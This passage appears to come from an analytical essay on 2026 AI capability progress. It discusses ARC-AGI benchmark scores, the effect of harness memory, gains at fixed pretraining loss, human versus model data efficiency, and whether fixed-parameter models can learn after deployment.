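| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
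| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

The o3 score comes from the ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues (2025), and the March and July scores come from Zeng and colleagues. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September scores, and Mowshowitz's reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 give the November scores.

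The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it gets too long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness, but Sol completed all six with OpenAI's adapted one.

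Most of GPT-6 Astra's improvement over Sol came from the model, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with Astra's near-perfect result. The harness certainly accounts for the 37 points between Astra's two scores. But Sol scored 7.78 per cent on the semi-private games and 13.33 per cent on the public ones, and tripling those figures gives only 23 and 40 per cent. With the standard harness, Astra scored eight times as much as Sol, assuming that ARC Prize did not change that harness between July and September. The extra features supply memory, since they contain no information about any game.

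Zeng and colleagues' own harness, Schema, supplies more than memory. It has a model write the rules of each game as a computer program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games this way, and two Claude models together scored 99 per cent. Rerunning low-scoring games and keeping the better result raised both figures. The models' parameters did not change, but people had supplied a good method for learning, which Chollet would count as prior knowledge. ARC Prize later saw GPT-6 Astra do something similar by itself. It reduced unfamiliar games to logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking them and planning its moves.

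ARC Prize also found that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. This count excludes reasoning, and a model can write thousands of tokens of it between moves. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. Maximum effort also cost less, about $26,000 compared with $48,000, because better-planned games took fewer moves. Computation can thus replace some of the experience that a system would otherwise need.

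These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that language models only retrieve stored answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models can adapt beyond this kind of game. The semi-private games were new to the models, but developers had known the format since March and could have built thousands of similar games for practice. Developers also engineered systems to do well on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the benchmark's annual competition rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent in a year, with open-source systems that run offline. The clearest evidence of adaptability would be how well Astra or Fable 5.2 does on an entirely new kind of test on the day the test is released.

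### What changed between the models

The rise in ARC scores does not show what data and parameters contributed, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed how many parameters these models have, how much text they trained on, or which tasks they practised in reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's base models improved quickly in 2026, but the company was also changing other things. For example, draganover (2026) writes in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes text through the same layers several times and so does more computation per token without needing more parameters.

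*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had estimated. Better methods made up the difference, so attributing these models' abilities to scale would have been largely wrong.

### Gains at constant loss

Comparing models whose base models predict text equally well controls for that ability. According to Faisal, o3 had almost the same loss as GPT-4o and o1, but scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while GPT-4o scored 127. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140.

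The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126 and Claude Fable 5, which came out more than three years later, at 162. The two versions of the index may not match exactly, but o3 apparently gained more than half of that 36-point difference over GPT-4o without a better base model.

Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. The published scores do not separate the effect of this training from that of longer written reasoning, because the training taught the model to use long reasoning well.

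The first ARC-AGI test is a better guide to adaptability than an overall capability score. On its 2025 leaderboard, GPT-4o solved about 5 per cent of the puzzles and o3 solved 53 per cent at its medium setting. In his June 2025 talk, Chollet said enlarging base models about 50,000-fold had raised scores on this test only from zero to roughly 10 per cent. The base model's skill at prediction does not explain o3's advantage, though practice on similar puzzles may explain part of it.

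Ivanov's estimate of progress at fixed loss among open-weight models comes from a straight-line formula:

score = constant − b × loss + c × release date

The last term measures how much scores improve each year when loss stays the same. It came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so progress at fixed loss was 52 per cent as fast. All the models in the sample used written reasoning, so the estimate leaves out the jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1.

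The date term includes everything other than loss that improved over time, such as better practice tasks, longer reasoning and training on stronger models' answers. It therefore measures the improvement that pretraining loss doesn't explain, without identifying the cause. Pretraining still has a large role, since about half the pace of improvement depended on better base models. Faisal quotes Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one.

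### How much data people need

Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by about age 13. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. People usually cite this gap as evidence that models learn inefficiently, but the comparison is unfair in several ways.

Much of the additional text that Llama 3 was trained on taught it about law, chemistry, programming and many other subjects that a 13-year-old knows little about. In BabyLM, a competition that Alex Warstadt and colleagues launched in 2023, researchers train models on no more text than a child encounters. The best entries did about as well on tests of grammar as models trained on far more text, though they learned much less about the world.

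Children also learn from what they see, but vision can't explain the whole gap. By a common estimate, the eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. Over 13 years of waking life, that comes to roughly 340 terabytes, several times the 60 terabytes of text used to train a model like Llama 3. But most of what people see is highly repetitive, and children who are blind from birth still learn language and reason well.

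Evolution gives people a head start too. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, so it cannot contain a large store of facts. Chollet describes evolution as a very narrow channel for passing on information, and expects people to inherit only limited knowledge about stable features of the world. A few hundred megabytes would still be more than enough to encode a good learning method. If people do inherit such a method, models may be limited more by lacking it than by a shortage of data.

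Developers are trying to narrow the gap. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a discussion among that model's developers, records that they saw data efficiency as the next limit and that improvements came 10 to 20 per cent at a time. If these gains compounded, closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 60 to 120 of them.

None of this settles how efficiently a trained model learns something new. An adult starting a new job and a language model given a new task both already know a lot. ARC-AGI-3 compares people and models on that basis, and Astra learned simple games better than most people did. Nobody has shown the same for skills that take people weeks to learn. For example, a teenager can learn to drive with a few dozen hours of practice, but Chollet cites a finding that 30 million recorded situations were not enough for a network to learn to drive by imitation alone. That result dates from before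 2020, and researchers need newer comparisons on such tasks.

### Learning after deployment

A model's parameters hold what it learned in training, and they normally stay fixed after release until the next version. The model can still learn from its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. It can also write notes, which the harness supplies again later.

Models can learn faster from context than from training. A model can read a fact once in its context and use it in the next sentence. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed about 1,000 exposures to a fact during training to store knowledge at their full capacity, and Huang and colleagues found that small networks forgot a rare task between encounters. However, parameters can hold more information than context.

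If an employee takes in 20,000 words a day at work, a record of those words would fill a million-token context window in about 37 working days. The harness would then have to condense the record or search it for relevant parts. Condensing works well when someone can tell which details will matter later. Games in ARC-AGI-3 have few rules and a limited number of moves, so a short summary can hold most of what the model has learned. It is much harder to write down how to judge a difficult customer or tell when an unfamiliar machine is about to fail.

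Changing a model's parameters during a task can help it adapt. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues (2024) adjusted language models on the examples in each ARC puzzle before asking for an answer. The adjustment raised the models' accuracy up to sixfold, and a model with 8 billion parameters solved 53 per cent of a public set of puzzles. Faisal reports that the 2026 competition entries also made progress through test-time adaptation. Learning during the task can therefore make up for a good deal of missing scale in small models.

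Continually updating a commercial model's parameters is difficult. One set of parameters usually serves millions of people, so updates from one customer's work could expose private information to another. New learning can overwrite old skills, and a model that changes every day may no longer behave as it did when its developer tested it for safety. Developers avoid these problems by releasing new versions, but a new version doesn't automatically learn what one company taught the old version through months of notes and corrections.

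### What the claim could mean

The claim that parameters and data alone cannot make a model generally adaptable varies greatly in strength, depending on whether "data" includes practice and whether the system can keep a memory.

The claim that data and parameters alone cannot make a model adaptable is largely right about the models built so far. Pretraining on varied data does produce some adaptability, because it teaches models to learn new tasks from a prompt. But much larger base models made little progress on the first ARC-AGI test, while o3 did about ten times as well as GPT-4o at the same loss. Pachocki's idea that later methods harness what pretraining supplies is compatible with this result, because an ability that a base model cannot use without further training is of little help on a new task. No one knows whether a far larger base model could do without the later stages, and developers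 have little reason to find out when reinforcement learning is available.

The claim that training alone cannot make a model adaptable is much weaker if training includes reinforcement learning. Practice generates data that no one wrote, so the limits of human text no longer apply in the same way. In eight months, systems trained this way went from almost no success on ARC-AGI-3 to learning its games more efficiently than most people. They also used memory and a lot of computation at test time, but models learn to use both well through reinforcement learning.

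The compute that reinforcement learning requires may be a more serious obstacle than any theoretical limit. A pass-or-fail reward gives the model at most one bit of information for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining gives it a correction at every token. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the benefits of more reinforcement learning and more reasoning at test time in OpenAI's models. Matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies could afford such increases while they were spending little on reinforcement learning, but Ord expected the increases to become impractical soon.

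That estimate predates the Astra models, and better methods may have changed the ratio. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, but they are unsure how far progress still depends on better pretraining. Even if they are right, a system that excels at research where it can check its results may adapt less well where feedback is slow or a matter of opinion. METR has evidence that models do worse on such tasks, which is a reason to doubt that practice on checkable tasks will carry over fully.

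A model with fixed parameters can learn if it has somewhere to store what it finds out and a good procedure for using it. Similarly, an ordinary computer can run a new program without any change to its circuits, because the program is in its memory. The ARC-AGI-3 results are an example of such learning, and the large gain from preserving earlier reasoning suggests that poor memory had been hiding some of the models' ability to learn.

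The objection is stronger for learning that lasts months than for learning that lasts hours. A system that relies on notes has to put its experience into words, then find and reread the right note each time it is needed. People who practise a skill eventually stop needing the instructions. Better notes and longer contexts may be enough for many jobs, but no published test has compared a fixed model with people learning the same unfamiliar work over several months.
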